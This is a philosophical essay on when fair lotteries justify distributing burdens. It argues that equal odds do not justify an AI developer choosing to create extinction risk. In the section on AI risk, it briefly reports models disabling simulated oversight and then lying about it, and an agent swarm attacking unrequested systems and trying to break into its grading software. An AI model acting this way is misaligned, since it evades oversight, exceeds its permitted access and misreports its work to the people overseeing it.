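# Fair lotteries for unavoidable burdens and the catastrophic risks that AI developers choose to create

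## What are fair lotteries, and what risk do AI developers create?

A fair lottery picks among claimants at random, giving each the same chance. Courts use lotteries to find jurors, several countries use them to allocate public housing, and governments have used them to choose soldiers. Lotteries interest philosophers and political scientists because they seem to conflict with the basic expectation that a just decision about people rests on reasons for treating one differently from another. Many of them still hold that a lottery is just when people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided.

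Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal need and equal prospects if they receive it. A doctor tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The patient who loses may die, but she had the same chance as the other patient, and it is hard to say what the doctor should have done instead. Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, a set of lectures on decisions by lot, reports occasional similar lotteries in practice for scarce medical resources such as kidney machines.

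Suppose a company releases an AI system it believes has some chance of killing everyone. The company favours no one, and each person alive faces the same odds, as each patient did. Does what makes the coin toss fair help to justify the release? People in the industry already discuss the risk in terms of games of chance. A researcher who quit Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, warned that the leading laboratories are "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the image of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

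### Terms for judging a lottery

The coin suits the two patients because their claims are equal. A claim is a reason to give someone a good or spare them a burden because we owe it to them. If a woman has promised her ladder to one neighbour, he has a claim to it. The street might look better if she lent it to another neighbour, who wants to paint his house. That is also a reason to lend it, but it isn't a claim, because she doesn't owe a better-looking street to anyone in particular.

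Augustine already made equal claims the condition for drawing lots, in a passage that Elster quotes. He imagines someone with a thing to give away that two people ask for but cannot share, where neither has a greater need or a stronger claim on the giver. Augustine writes that the giver could not act more justly than by choosing between them by lot. Thomas Aquinas later cited the passage when he discussed lots as a way of seeking God's judgment, but Elster finds nothing in it to support that reading. Augustine seems to treat the lot simply as a just way of deciding between two people. A random draw that gives people unequal chances is not a fair lottery as defined above. In Georgia's land lottery of 1832, for example, most citizens had one chance, while orphans, veterans of the Revolutionary War and some others had two.

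Augustine's gift is also indivisible, which means that splitting it would destroy its value or make matters worse. Philosophy Talk's *The Luck of the Draw* (2008), a radio programme with the political scientist Peter Stone as guest, gives the example of 100 free cinema tickets and 101 people who want one. Someone must go without, because tearing a ticket in half would make it useless. Stone calls such goods "lumpy". A kidney is lumpy, but a loaf of bread can be divided, so two hungry people with equal claims to it should normally get half each.

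Judgments about a lottery also depend on when one makes them. Two friends who toss a coin for a spare concert ticket are equal ex ante, meaning that their prospects are the same before the outcome is known. They are unequal ex post, judged by what actually happens, because only one of them hears the concert. The same two standards apply to the person who decides. Elster borrows the example of a military commander who chooses his strategy by throwing dice, which can be rational ex ante because it makes the choice hard for the enemy to predict. If the strategy fails disastrously, however, a congressional inquiry judging him ex post is unlikely to accept that reasoning as a defence.

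"Chance" can mean objective chance, which is how open an outcome really is, or epistemic probability, which is how likely the outcome is given what someone knows. Once a coin has landed under somebody's hand, the outcome is settled, but a person who has not looked should still give heads a probability of one half. Elster argues that epistemic randomness may be enough for people to see a lottery as fair. In an example he takes from Thomas Gataker's 1619 treatise on lots, two travellers who disagree about the road let the flight of the next bird decide. Natural causes determine the bird's flight, but neither traveller can foresee or steer it. The method fails if one of them can. In a story from Herodotus, Darius and his rivals agreed that the empire should go to the man whose horse neighed first at a given place, but Darius had arranged for his horse to be there earlier with a mare.

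The philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced a distinction between brute luck and option luck. Brute luck is luck that a person could not reasonably have avoided, such as a tree falling on their parked car. Option luck results from a gamble that the person chose to take, such as losing a month's wages at roulette. A single event can involve both. If a driver gambles on beating a red light and hits a pedestrian, the driver has bad option luck and the pedestrian has bad brute luck.

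Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed, is the moral theory that an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Suppose a man wants to practise the drums at three in the morning. His neighbours would lose sleep if a principle allowed this, whereas he would only have to practise in the afternoon if it were forbidden. His burden is much smaller, so he cannot reasonably reject the prohibition. Scanlon's version compares individual people's complaints rather than starting by adding up everyone's gains and losses, so it is a natural theory to use when asking what we owe to each person who might suffer from a risky act.

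### Lots for burdens

Lotteries are used to assign burdens as well as goods, so the comparison doesn't fail merely because a kidney is a good and the release of a dangerous system imposes a burden. Elster names the military draft and jury selection as the two major cases of social decision by lot in contemporary Western societies. A blog post that accompanied Philosophy Talk's *The Luck of the Draw* explains that a draft lottery seemed a good way to keep privileged and well-connected men from gaming the system.

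Much of the older evidence in Elster comes from Gataker. In Geneva, priests drew lots to decide who would visit the infected at the pesthouse during epidemics. Augustine recommended lots to ministers under persecution who could not agree on who should stay at their posts and who should flee. Starving sailors followed the custom of the sea and chose by lottery whom the others would eat. A fair lottery for a burden also needs a properly random draw, which is harder to achieve than it looks. The American draft lottery of 1940 used serial numbers from 1 to 9,000, but the first 2,400 draws produced no number between 300 and 600, which would almost never happen in a well-mixed draw.

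Randomness alone does not make a distribution of burdens just. The Philosophy Talk post imagines a state that assigns tax rates by lot, and calls the result absurdly unjust. Taxpayers differ in their ability to pay, and under Stone's rule a lottery is appropriate only when no relevant differences among people remain.

The burden in the pesthouse was unavoidable because someone would bear it whatever the decision-maker did, and the only open question was who. Elster also gives examples of avoidable burdens. Armies that practised decimation killed one hostage or treacherous soldier in ten, though no shortage forced them to kill any. In Shirley Jackson's short story "The Lottery", the inhabitants of a New England village draw lots each June and stone the loser to death. Elster thinks the story is powerful because the sacrifice has no perceived point. Running the draw honestly would not explain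 why anyone had to die.

### The risk from advanced AI

The catastrophic risk is that advanced AI kills most or all people, or does comparable harm that nobody can reverse. Harms that AI systems already cause, such as fraud and faulty advice, are far less severe. The fullest official account is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report discusses extinction mainly under the heading of loss of control, which covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

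That would require three things. The systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, such as planning over long periods and evading oversight. They would need a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. And people would have to deploy them where they had, or could gain, enough access to do damage. The harmful propensity could arise without anyone's malice, because developers train models on examples and cannot fully predict what a model will learn from them. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A system whose learned goals conflict with what its developers intended is called "misaligned". In other laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms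 and then produced false statements about what they had done.

Misuse could also cause a disaster. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control. Agents still consistently failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Events in 2026 have cast some doubt on that assessment. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, and tried to break into the software that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks a more capable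 swarm with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage, but his example is a takeover of the internet that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far less severe than extinction. The incident is evidence that agents can behave in harmful, unintended ways outside a laboratory exercise, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat a determined human response.

Developers themselves acknowledge the larger danger. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its October 2026 prospectus for its initial public offering, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. The company adds that this concern exists within its own organisation, and that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole insurance industry. Companies about to sell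 shares commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the University of Florida professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the warning shows that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to disclose it, but not how probable the company thinks it is.

Individuals have been more willing to give figures. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September 2026 another Anthropic researcher gave a chance of more than 10% that AI "could kill all humans", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, says this estimate covers the next decade. In an interview reported in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, Nate Soares of the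 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment, puts the chance that humanity does not have another ten years at more than 50%. Most researchers and industry leaders do not go that far. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find such outcomes implausible, because they think either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

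These figures are hard to compare because the researcher and Soares are talking about roughly a decade, while Nolan gives no time limit for Amodei's range. That range also covers AI in general, so it cannot be used as the probability that one company's release of one model kills everyone. The imagined release at the start is simpler than any real one in this respect.

Nobody has established a probability of AI catastrophe. All the estimates are epistemic probabilities based on judgments about systems that do not yet exist. Someone who says that a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads can point to its symmetry and to long records of earlier tosses, but no such record exists for advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement among experts to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.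 People agree much more widely that the risk deserves attention than on how large it is. In 2023, the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for making the reduction of that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, without giving a figure for it.

Amodei objects to the comparison with dice because it implies a fixed risk. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero, and that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers can make the risks much worse by doing their work badly, and that safeguards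 solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good practice will be enough, and he regards even Anthropic's standards as "woefully inadequate". The two disagree about how far careful work can lower the risks once systems become much more capable than their developers.

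## When does a lottery make an allocation just?

The political scientist Peter Stone gives one of the most precise answers to this question in his article "Why Lotteries Are Just" (2007) and his book *The Luck of the Draw* (2011). Under his "just lottery rule", an agent who "must allocate a scarce homogeneous lumpy good" among people with homogeneous claims, under "conditions of indeterminacy", has to do so by a fair lottery. Stone calls a good "lumpy" if it is indivisible. MacKay and Cohn (2023) quote the rule in full in *Public Policy Experiments Without Equipoise* because researchers who test a public policy often give a benefit to some people and withhold it from others, and need to know when they may fairly choose between them by lot.

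### The conditions of the rule

Indeterminacy means that the claimants have equally strong claims, so there is no reason to give the good to one rather than another. Real claimants usually differ in some way that might matter. In *The Fairness of Lotteries*, Veldhuijzen (2022) imagines a surgeon with one kidney and two patients, Anne and Ben, who have waited equally long and will both die without it. If the kidney would give Anne five more years and Ben ten, the surgeon may have reason to choose Ben. She has less reason to do so if Anne would gain nine years and Ben ten. The patients also differ in other ways that might matter, since Anne is a lawyer who has helped many poor people for free and Ben is a single parent.

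Moral theories disagree about which of these facts determine whether the two claims are equal. As MacKay and Cohn explain, utilitarians would look for the allocation that produces the most happiness, whereas prioritarians would also consider how badly off each person is. Desert theorists might ask whether a person's own irresponsibility caused their need. People who accept Stone's rule can therefore disagree about whether it applies to Anne and Ben.

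The allocator may also know too little to tell the claimants apart. MacKay and Cohn allow her to treat similarly placed people as having equal claims in that case. But they add that she may have a duty to find out more when this would not be unreasonably burdensome, so she cannot make claims equal by refusing to investigate.

Requiring both the good and the claims to be homogeneous keeps the problem simple. A good is homogeneous if all units are equally useful to a recipient, and claims are homogeneous if each person has a claim to only one unit. A draw for flats of very different sizes would not meet the first condition, and a draw among families who need different numbers of school places would not meet the second.

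Lumpiness is less common than it seems. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, defends the decision of the council in Brighton and Hove, in England, to allocate school places by lot. He points out that people can share some indivisible things by taking turns. Two drivers can use one parking place on alternate days, but children can't practicably swap schools every week. People can also divide the value of a thing with money. If two people find a casket on a beach, one can pay the other for her half. Saunders does not want to treat organs this way, because the rich could then buy themselves longer lives. MacKay and Cohn doubt that cash grants are lumpy, since half a grant may still help a family. If grants can be divided, it may be wrong to give some families the whole grant by lot and the others nothing.

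A good is scarce when there are fewer units than claimants. MacKay and Cohn also require the scarcity to be legitimate. They argue that nobody's claim should go unmet for longer than such a shortage requires, and that researchers should not manufacture scarcity to get a better experiment. In 2010 the Zambian government launched a programme of grants, worth about US$12 a month, for families with young children in three very poor districts. The ministry responsible could not afford to pay every eligible family immediately, so researchers chose by lot which families would start in January 2011 and which would wait. If the ministry had held back money it could have paid out, to give the researchers a comparison group, the same draw would have been unfair.

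This condition concerns benefits that somebody withholds, and MacKay and Cohn do not discuss risks. But the condition means that to judge a lottery, one has to consider why there was anything to draw lots for as well as what the odds were.

Stone's rule requires lotteries in some cases without ruling them out in others. MacKay and Cohn argue that researchers may also draw lots for a scarce benefit that nobody has a claim to. Someone with a spare concert ticket and no obligations to anyone could do the same.

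### The sanitizing effect

Stone argues that the agent should draw lots instead of choosing someone because a lottery has a "sanitizing effect": it keeps bad reasons out of the decision. Suppose a head teacher has one place left and two children with equal claims to it. If she chooses between them herself, she may act on something like a friendship with one child's parents or a dislike of the other child's accent. These are bad reasons, since the only good ones concern the strength of the children's claims, and the claims are equal. If she assigns each child a side of a coin and then tosses it, her preferences can no longer affect the result, because she cannot foresee which child will get the place.

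Stone derives this from a principle of impartiality. According to MacKay and Cohn, he holds that agents should allocate goods by the strength of people's claims "and only claim strength". A lottery keeps the head teacher from violating that principle once she can no longer use the claims to decide.

A coin toss excludes good reasons as well as bad ones. If one of the children were deaf and only this school had a teacher trained to help her, the toss would give her no better chance of a place. Stone therefore weighs the bad reasons that a lottery excludes against the good ones. A town that picked its surgeons by lot would end bribery in appointments, but it would lose far more by ignoring skill. When claims are equal, the comparison is easy because the lottery excludes no good reasons. Equal claims are a special case of a more general test, which could still allow a lottery where some minor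 good reasons remained and the danger of corruption was severe.

Stone (2010) argues in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* that three common arguments for drawing lots all depend on keeping reasons out of the choice. The first is that lotteries can settle a choice when the reasons for choosing have run out, the second is that they are fair, and the third is that they improve incentives. The third also depends on keeping reasons out, though less obviously. If a city chooses by lot which restaurants to inspect, owners gain nothing by trying to win over the inspectors, because an inspector's reasons for skipping a kitchen can't influence the choice.

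A lottery can only sanitize the choice among the options included in it. People still decide, for their own reasons, whether to hold the draw, whom to include and what the winners or losers will get. A prejudiced head teacher could leave one of three families off the list and then toss a fair coin between the other two. MacKay and Cohn guard against this by requiring that the people in the draw have stronger claims than those outside it. A fair draw helps even less when holding it was itself the mistake, as it was for the villagers in Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery".

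### Burdens and the word "must"

Stone states his rule in terms of goods, but his wider subject includes at least some burdens. Veldhuijzen reports that Stone's book describes allocative lotteries as ways to distribute goods or assign responsibilities, and the book's catalogue description mentions the military draft. But we can't tell from any of this how to apply the rule to a burden.

The natural way to extend the case for lotteries from goods to burdens is to treat being spared as the good. Suppose a commander has to send one of two soldiers on a dangerous patrol. A night in camp is scarce and indivisible, and the soldiers have equal claims to it, so the commander should draw lots. Veldhuijzen holds that the principles of fairness are the same for duties as for goods. He does not argue for this, but the soldiers' case seems to support it.

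It does so, however, only because one of them has to go. If the commander can cancel the patrol, both soldiers can have a night in camp, so a night in camp is no longer scarce and the rule doesn't apply. The rule as MacKay and Cohn quote it doesn't state that a burden must be unavoidable, but this requirement follows from two of its terms, "scarce" and "must allocate", once we extend the rule from goods to burdens.

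"Must allocate" could mean that the agent has no alternative, or that the alternatives are wrong. A hospital must give a kidney to someone only in the second sense, because it could throw the kidney away but that would be wrong. This second sense fits the conditions that Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, sets for any theory of justice that supports fair lotteries: efficiency of outcomes, fairness of outcomes and fairness of treatment. Efficiency requires us to make someone better off when we can do so without making anyone else worse off. If the hospital throws the kidney away, a patient dies whom it could have saved without harming anyone else.

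Efficiency rules out imposing a pointless burden on anyone. If the patrol would achieve nothing, sending nobody makes one soldier better off and the other no worse off. The commander should therefore keep both soldiers in camp, for the same reason that the hospital should give the kidney to someone.

Many optional burdens serve a purpose, though. If the patrol protected a village, cancelling it would leave the villagers worse off, so efficiency in this sense would not settle whether to send it. The commander would have to show that the villagers' safety justified the danger to a soldier, and only then would a lottery be a good way to choose which soldier to send.

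### Other explanations of why lotteries are fair

Other accounts of what makes a lottery fair might depend less than Stone's on the allocation being forced. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either is unfair to the other. An equal chance gives each patient what Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", which reduces the unfairness without removing it. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that some unfairness must remain because fairness in this sense is comparative, like being equally rich, and only one patient's claim has been met. Veldhuijzen notes that perfect fairness would mean withholding the kidney from both. On Broome's account, then, fairness alone never requires anyone to allocate the kidney. The reason to allocate it is to save a life,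 and the lottery limits the unfairness of doing so. When nobody has to bear a burden, we can satisfy everyone's claim to be spared, fully and equally, so no surrogate is needed.

Saunders also regards an equal chance as a second-best substitute for the good itself. He thinks people dislike school lotteries because they really want the same education for every child. He accepts that giving the good to nobody, the only way to ensure that neither claimant ends up with more, is sometimes right. If only half the runners in a race have shoes, he agrees that it seems fair to make everyone run barefoot, since what matters to each runner is how her equipment compares with the others'. But a school place has value of its own, so leaving it empty would be a "gratuitous waste". Saunders is more explicit about the need to allocate than Stone's rule is. He writes that sending one of two equally deserving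 children to a worse school is regrettable, but is a choice "that we cannot avoid making".

Saunders also disagrees with Stone about contractualism. Stone doubted that many theories of this kind could explain why lotteries are just. The economist John Harsanyi, for example, asked which policy people would choose if each of them had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Suppose a white child and a black child have equal claims to one school place. Someone with an equal chance of being either child has a one-half chance of the place whether the school tosses a coin or always admits the white child, so Harsanyi's test rates the fair policy and the racist one equally. Saunders accepts this as a defect in Harsanyi's theory, but he thinks that Scanlon's version avoids it. The actual black child knows who she is and can reasonably reject a policy that gives her no chance, while neither child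 has a reason to reject a fair draw.

Every procedure in that comparison gives the place to one of the children. When the draw is for a burden that nobody has to bear, each person can also propose a principle that spares everyone. Saunders's argument shows that an equal claimant may reject a worse chance than the others have, but not that she must accept an equal chance of a harm that no one needed to suffer.

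In "Let Them Eat Chances" (1996), David Wasserman argues that a lottery's value is expressive, because by drawing lots the allocator shows the claimants that she respects them as equals. He gives up the idea that a lottery distributes anything besides the good. An allocator could send this message even if nothing forced her to allocate, so Wasserman's explanation depends least on necessity. But the message is about the claimants' standing relative to one another. A commander who drew lots between two soldiers for a pointless patrol would show that he valued them equally, but also that he valued neither very highly.

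George Sher's "What Makes a Lottery Fair?" (1980), as Stone reads it, makes fairness depend on whether the people with the strongest claims would permit the procedure if asked. This keeps out bias, because no claimant is likely to permit a procedure she knows is rigged against her. It does not require a random device. Veldhuijzen mentions Wasserman's suggestion that even a contest for the largest pancreas could be a lottery, and people who knew nothing about their own pancreases might well agree to one. Claimants could also permit a draw that nobody needed to hold, as friends do when they draw lots for a dare. Sher's test can therefore allow lotteries for avoidable burdens if the people exposed to them would agree, though they have an obvious reason to refuse if the alternative is that no one bears the burden.

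### Must we use a lottery at all?

Some philosophers think there is no duty for these explanations to justify. In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning imagines two castaways and a lifeboat that can reach only one of them in time. Nothing distinguishes the two. Many writers believe that the rescuer must give them equal chances, but Henning examines three defences of that requirement and finds none convincing. He objects to blaming a rescuer who simply picks one of the castaways, but not to using a lottery, which can settle the matter quickly and spare the rescuer an agonising choice.

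Henning mainly argues against the claim that a chance of rescue is a substitute for rescue. Saunders supports the claim by pointing out that almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. Henning agrees, and thinks they are right to prefer it, but denies that this makes a chance a benefit of its own. He imagines several hungry people and one can of food. If can openers are handed out before the can, everyone should want an opener, but nobody would conclude that the people left with an opener and no can have received a substitute for a meal.

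Henning then asks you to imagine that you are one of the castaways. The rescuer might either toss a coin or save the person whose name is on a piece of paper. The name was written earlier without a lottery, and you have no idea whose it is. As far as you can tell, your chance of survival is one half either way. If an equal chance from a lottery were a good in itself, you should prefer the coin and be willing to give something up to get it. You might have to prefer it even if you thought your name was slightly more likely than the other castaway's to be on the paper. Henning considers this absurd because it counts the same prospect of survival twice.

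Saunders could reply that the piece of paper is also a fair lottery. He holds that equal epistemic probabilities are enough, so even a biased coin is fair if the person who calls it does not know which way it is biased. Henning anticipates this reply and objects that, if the paper is a fair lottery, the substitute for rescue is merely not knowing whether you will be rescued, and it is hard to see why that should satisfy anybody's claim. I think this objection is strong enough to defeat the idea that chances compensate the losers. Stone also rejects the idea, arguing that if chances were compensation, the losers ought to receive larger chances than the winners, which is impossible.

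Stone's own account is less vulnerable to Henning's examples because it does not treat chances as benefits. It also gives a reason not to let the rescuer pick on a whim. She may believe that she has no preference and still favour the castaway who looks more like her. Even if she doesn't, the other castaway has no way of knowing that. In *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, Stone argues that fairness of treatment lies in the allocator's intentions and cannot be seen in the final allocation, so publicity is indispensable to it. A visible coin toss gives the loser evidence about intentions that she could not otherwise inspect. This is a good reason for public institutions to use lotteries, but a weaker one for a lone rescuer who answers to no one and is confident of her impartiality.

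Stone's emphasis on intentions raises a different difficulty, because an allocator's intentions may not match the actual probabilities. An official might draw names from a drum that, unknown to her, gives one claimant two chances in three. She has favoured nobody, but the chances are unequal. Another official might try to cheat by picking a coin that he believes is loaded but is actually fair. The claimants then have equal chances despite his partiality. If equal chances are what make a lottery just, impartial intentions are neither sufficient nor necessary for a just lottery. Stone could answer that the first official treated the claimants justly and the second did not, even though the second official's coin was fair. That answer is consistent, but it makes equal probability look more like a safeguard against partiality than what justice requires.

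Another objection is that even a perfect draw can leave the losers unjustly worse off. The patient who doesn't get the kidney suffers bad brute luck, because nobody could reasonably expect her to refuse to enter a draw for her life. Someone who loses a coin toss for a concert ticket, by contrast, could have stayed out of it. Egalitarians who think it unjust for people to be worse off through brute luck must conclude that the patient's loss is unjust, even though the lottery was fair and the hospital was right to hold it.

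Stone can resist this conclusion because he counts efficiency as part of justice. On his view, wasting the kidney would be unjust, the hospital could not give it to both patients, and it chose between them impartially, so the loser has suffered no injustice. Egalitarians can reply that efficiency is a separate value from justice. Throwing the kidney away would be foolish and wrong, because saving a life easily outweighs making the patients equal, but the equality would still count in favour of doing so.

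The egalitarian view seems closer to what we would say to the patient who lost. We would not deny that she had something to regret on grounds of fairness, but we would tell her that somebody had to lose, and that the hospital could have spared her that loss only by imposing it on the other patient or by letting them both die.

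## What changes when someone chose to create the burden?

Before a doctor chooses which of two patients gets a kidney machine, somebody has decided how many machines the hospital will own. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt separate these two decisions in *Tragic Choices* (1978). A first-order decision settles how much of a scarce good there will be, within natural limits, and a second-order decision settles who gets it. Decisions about burdens can be divided the same way. Somebody decides whether there will be a burden and how large, and somebody, often a different person, decides who will bear it.

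Most of the book's examples come from medical technology, where lives can depend on both decisions. According to *Tragic Choices* (1978), Kirkus Reviews' notice of the book, such decisions should become more common because the better societies become at producing new goods through technology, the more scarcity they are likely to have. For example, the need to ration kidney machines arose only after engineers built the first ones.

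A lottery can answer only the second-order question of who bears the burden. Suppose a general punishes a mutinous regiment by drawing lots and shooting one man in ten. He could also shoot one man in five, or nobody. Every soldier has the same chance of being shot as every other under each plan, so equal chances give the general no reason to prefer one plan to another. If equal chances were enough to justify shooting one man in ten, they would also justify shooting nine in ten.

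A lottery is also a bad way to decide whether to impose a burden at all. It keeps good reasons out of the choice as well as bad ones, and there are usually many good reasons for or against, such as what the burden would achieve and whether something less harmful would do. It would be irrational for a government to decide whether to go to war by tossing a coin, unless its reasons on both sides were evenly balanced.

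Elster makes a related point, taken from Gataker, that using a lottery is an intentional choice to let an unintentional process determine the outcome. The person who makes that choice is as responsible for it as for any other.

A fair second-order decision about who bears a burden can improve the first-order decision about whether to create it. If senators' sons are in a draft lottery, for example, senators may think harder before they vote for a war. But a fair lottery can also make the first-order decision worse. *Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era* (Perry and Zarsky, 2022) reports ethicists' observation that lotteries let decision-makers keep a clean conscience. Someone who caused a shortage might feel the same relief after an honest draw as a doctor who did nothing to cause it, but only the doctor is entitled to that relief.

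### Ten people, each with a 10% risk

Three cases show how much the first-order decision matters. In case A, ten people on an island have drunk poisoned water and the nurse has nine doses of the antidote. Half a dose does nothing, and no more antidote can arrive in time. She draws lots to decide who goes without, and that person dies.

In case B, the ten people are healthy. An operator owns a machine that will earn him a great deal of money if he starts it, but will also kill one of the ten at random. Everyone will live if he leaves it off, but he starts it.

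In case C, the operator's machine has a 90% chance of running harmlessly and a 10% chance of exploding and killing all ten people. It doesn't select anyone. Everyone would live if he left it off, but he again starts it.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of deaths to expect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that somebody dies | 100% | 100% | 10% |
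| Deaths if the decision-maker takes the safest course | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the ten people faces the same odds in every case. The average number of deaths is also the same, because a 10% chance of ten deaths averages out to one. The cases differ in what would have happened otherwise. The nurse's draw adds no deaths, because one person was going to die anyway. Nobody would have died without the operator's choice, which adds one death in case B and one on average in case C. We don't need a special theory of rights to see this difference, since someone who cared only about the number of deaths would see it too.

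Exactly one person will die in case A, so the ten people's chances of dying must add up to 100%. The nurse's 10% is therefore the lowest risk that all ten can have at once. If Maria demanded 5%, she would be asking the other nine to take on the missing five points between them. In cases B and C, the chances could all be zero. Maria can demand that nobody face any risk, and the only loss would be money for the operator.

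The nurse could tell the family of someone who died that somebody had to go without, and that she gave their relative the same chance as the others. The operator in case B could tell a family only that he gave their relative the same chance as the others. That would be true and worth something, because setting the machine to kill a person he disliked would have been a further wrong. But he would be answering a complaint about favouritism, when the family's main complaint is that he started the machine.

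The operator might have a better reason than money for starting the machine. Suppose the machine in case B makes a medicine that will save five people on another island. Some people would think he should start it, and others would say he may not kill one person to save five. Neither side would base its argument on the machine picking its victim at random.

In case C, the operator presses the switch without knowing whether the machine will explode, and an explosion would kill ten people instead of one. The case still looks less bad than case B because there is a 90% chance that he will hurt nobody. There is also no second-order decision to make, since either all ten die or none do. The imagined release of a dangerous AI system is case C with everyone alive in place of the ten. A company that points out that each person faces the same odds has described how the risk is distributed but hasn't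 justified creating it.

### Draft lotteries and hazardous sites

The history of the American draft shows that a draw can be good or bad regardless of whether the first-order decision behind it was right. According to Elster, poor mixing spoiled the draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970, and the 1971 lottery was done properly. The poor mixing in 1940 is no reason to stop believing that the United States was right to fight in the Second World War, and people who thought the Vietnam War was unjust had no reason to change their minds when the mixing improved in 1971.

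Three court cases challenged the results of the 1970 lottery, and the courts upheld the results each time. If the challengers had won, a new draw would have dealt with their complaint about the mixing, but it would not have helped a man who objected to the government sending anyone to Vietnam. Officials also had to decide how many men to call up. The draw only put men in order, so a man's number meant little until he knew how far down the list the army would go.

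Whether a draft resembles case A or case B depends on the war. If an invading army will conquer a country unless enough of its citizens fight, people will suffer whatever the government does, and a lottery is a good way to decide who has to fight. If the government starts a war it could have avoided, the burden on the soldiers was avoidable too, even if officials draw the numbers in exactly the same way.

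Economists have also proposed lotteries for siting hazardous facilities that every town wants built somewhere else. In *Wheel of Misfortune*, Kunreuther and Portney (1991) suggest a two-stage procedure. To address fairness, a lottery first picks one community as the potential site. Other communities can then bid to "win the site" together with a package of compensation, which addresses efficiency because the facility may end up with people who mind it less. The procedure always ends with a host, chosen either by the lottery or by the bidding.

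But this means the procedure can't end with a decision to build nothing. Kunreuther and Portney assume that every community on the list considers the project safe enough and would accept it for sufficient compensation. That assumption is reasonable for a planner who already knows the facility is needed, but the lottery is not a reasonable answer to residents who deny that need.

Been (1993) notes in *What's Fairness Got to Do with It* that opponents of a facility often say it should not be in anyone's backyard, because it is unnecessary or the wrong solution to the problem. She finds this argument in disputes over nuclear power plants, hazardous waste facilities and prisons, among others, and cites an article by Michael Heiman whose title describes a move from "Not in My Backyard" to "Not in Anybody's Backyard". A fair lottery is a good reply to someone who accepts that the town needs an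 incinerator and just wants it built near somebody else's house, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who thinks the town should recycle its rubbish instead.

People who object to every site for nuclear waste are not always right, because waste that already exists has to be somewhere, and leaving it beside the reactor that produced it is also a choice of site. The burden of storing that waste is unavoidable, as the death in case A was. But if someone proposes another reactor, the people who would live near its waste can still object to that waste being produced at all. The same public meeting might have to decide both where to store existing waste and whether to produce more, and a lottery would help only with the first decision.

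### Burdens that an earlier choice made unavoidable

A defender of lotteries could object that hardly any burden is unavoidable if we trace its causes back far enough. The shortage of kidneys depends partly on laws about donation. A lifeboat has too few seats because a shipowner chose a small boat. Even in case A, somebody decided to stock the clinic with nine doses. If a lottery were just only when no human choice contributed to the burden, it would almost never be just, and the coin toss between two patients would be as suspect as the operator's machine.

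The shortages during the Covid pandemic are a good test of this objection. Perry and Zarsky explain that early proposals for rationing, some of which recommended lotteries, took the potential scarcity of ventilators, intensive care beds, protective equipment, trained staff and medicines as given. One article they cite calls limiting access to treatment "not a discretionary decision, but a necessary response" to the pandemic. This was true for a doctor with a full ward, who could not make another ventilator overnight.

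A doctor in 2020 could not avoid the shortage of ventilators, but New York State could have avoided at least part of it. Perry and Zarsky mention that the state published guidelines for allocating ventilators in 2015. Officials had evidently thought about a shortage five years before the pandemic, when the state could still have bought more ventilators, though they may have had good reasons to spend the money on something else.

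So a burden is avoidable or unavoidable for a particular person at a particular time. This answers the objection, because a lottery is meant to justify only the decision of the person who holds it. A doctor's draw can be just even if the state was negligent, but fair draws in every hospital would not excuse a health minister who had ignored warnings of a ventilator shortage.

The objection is harder to answer when the same person makes both decisions. Suppose the island clinic has ten doses of the antidote, and a man sells one to a passing yacht owner who wants it as a souvenir. He then draws lots among the ten poisoned people for the remaining nine. At that point he ought to draw lots, as the nurse does, because it is the best option he has left. But he is responsible for the death in a way that she is not. If the draw could make up for the sale, anyone who wanted to do what the operator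 does in case B could escape blame by first bringing about case A. MacKay and Cohn guard against a milder form of this when they forbid researchers to manufacture scarcity.

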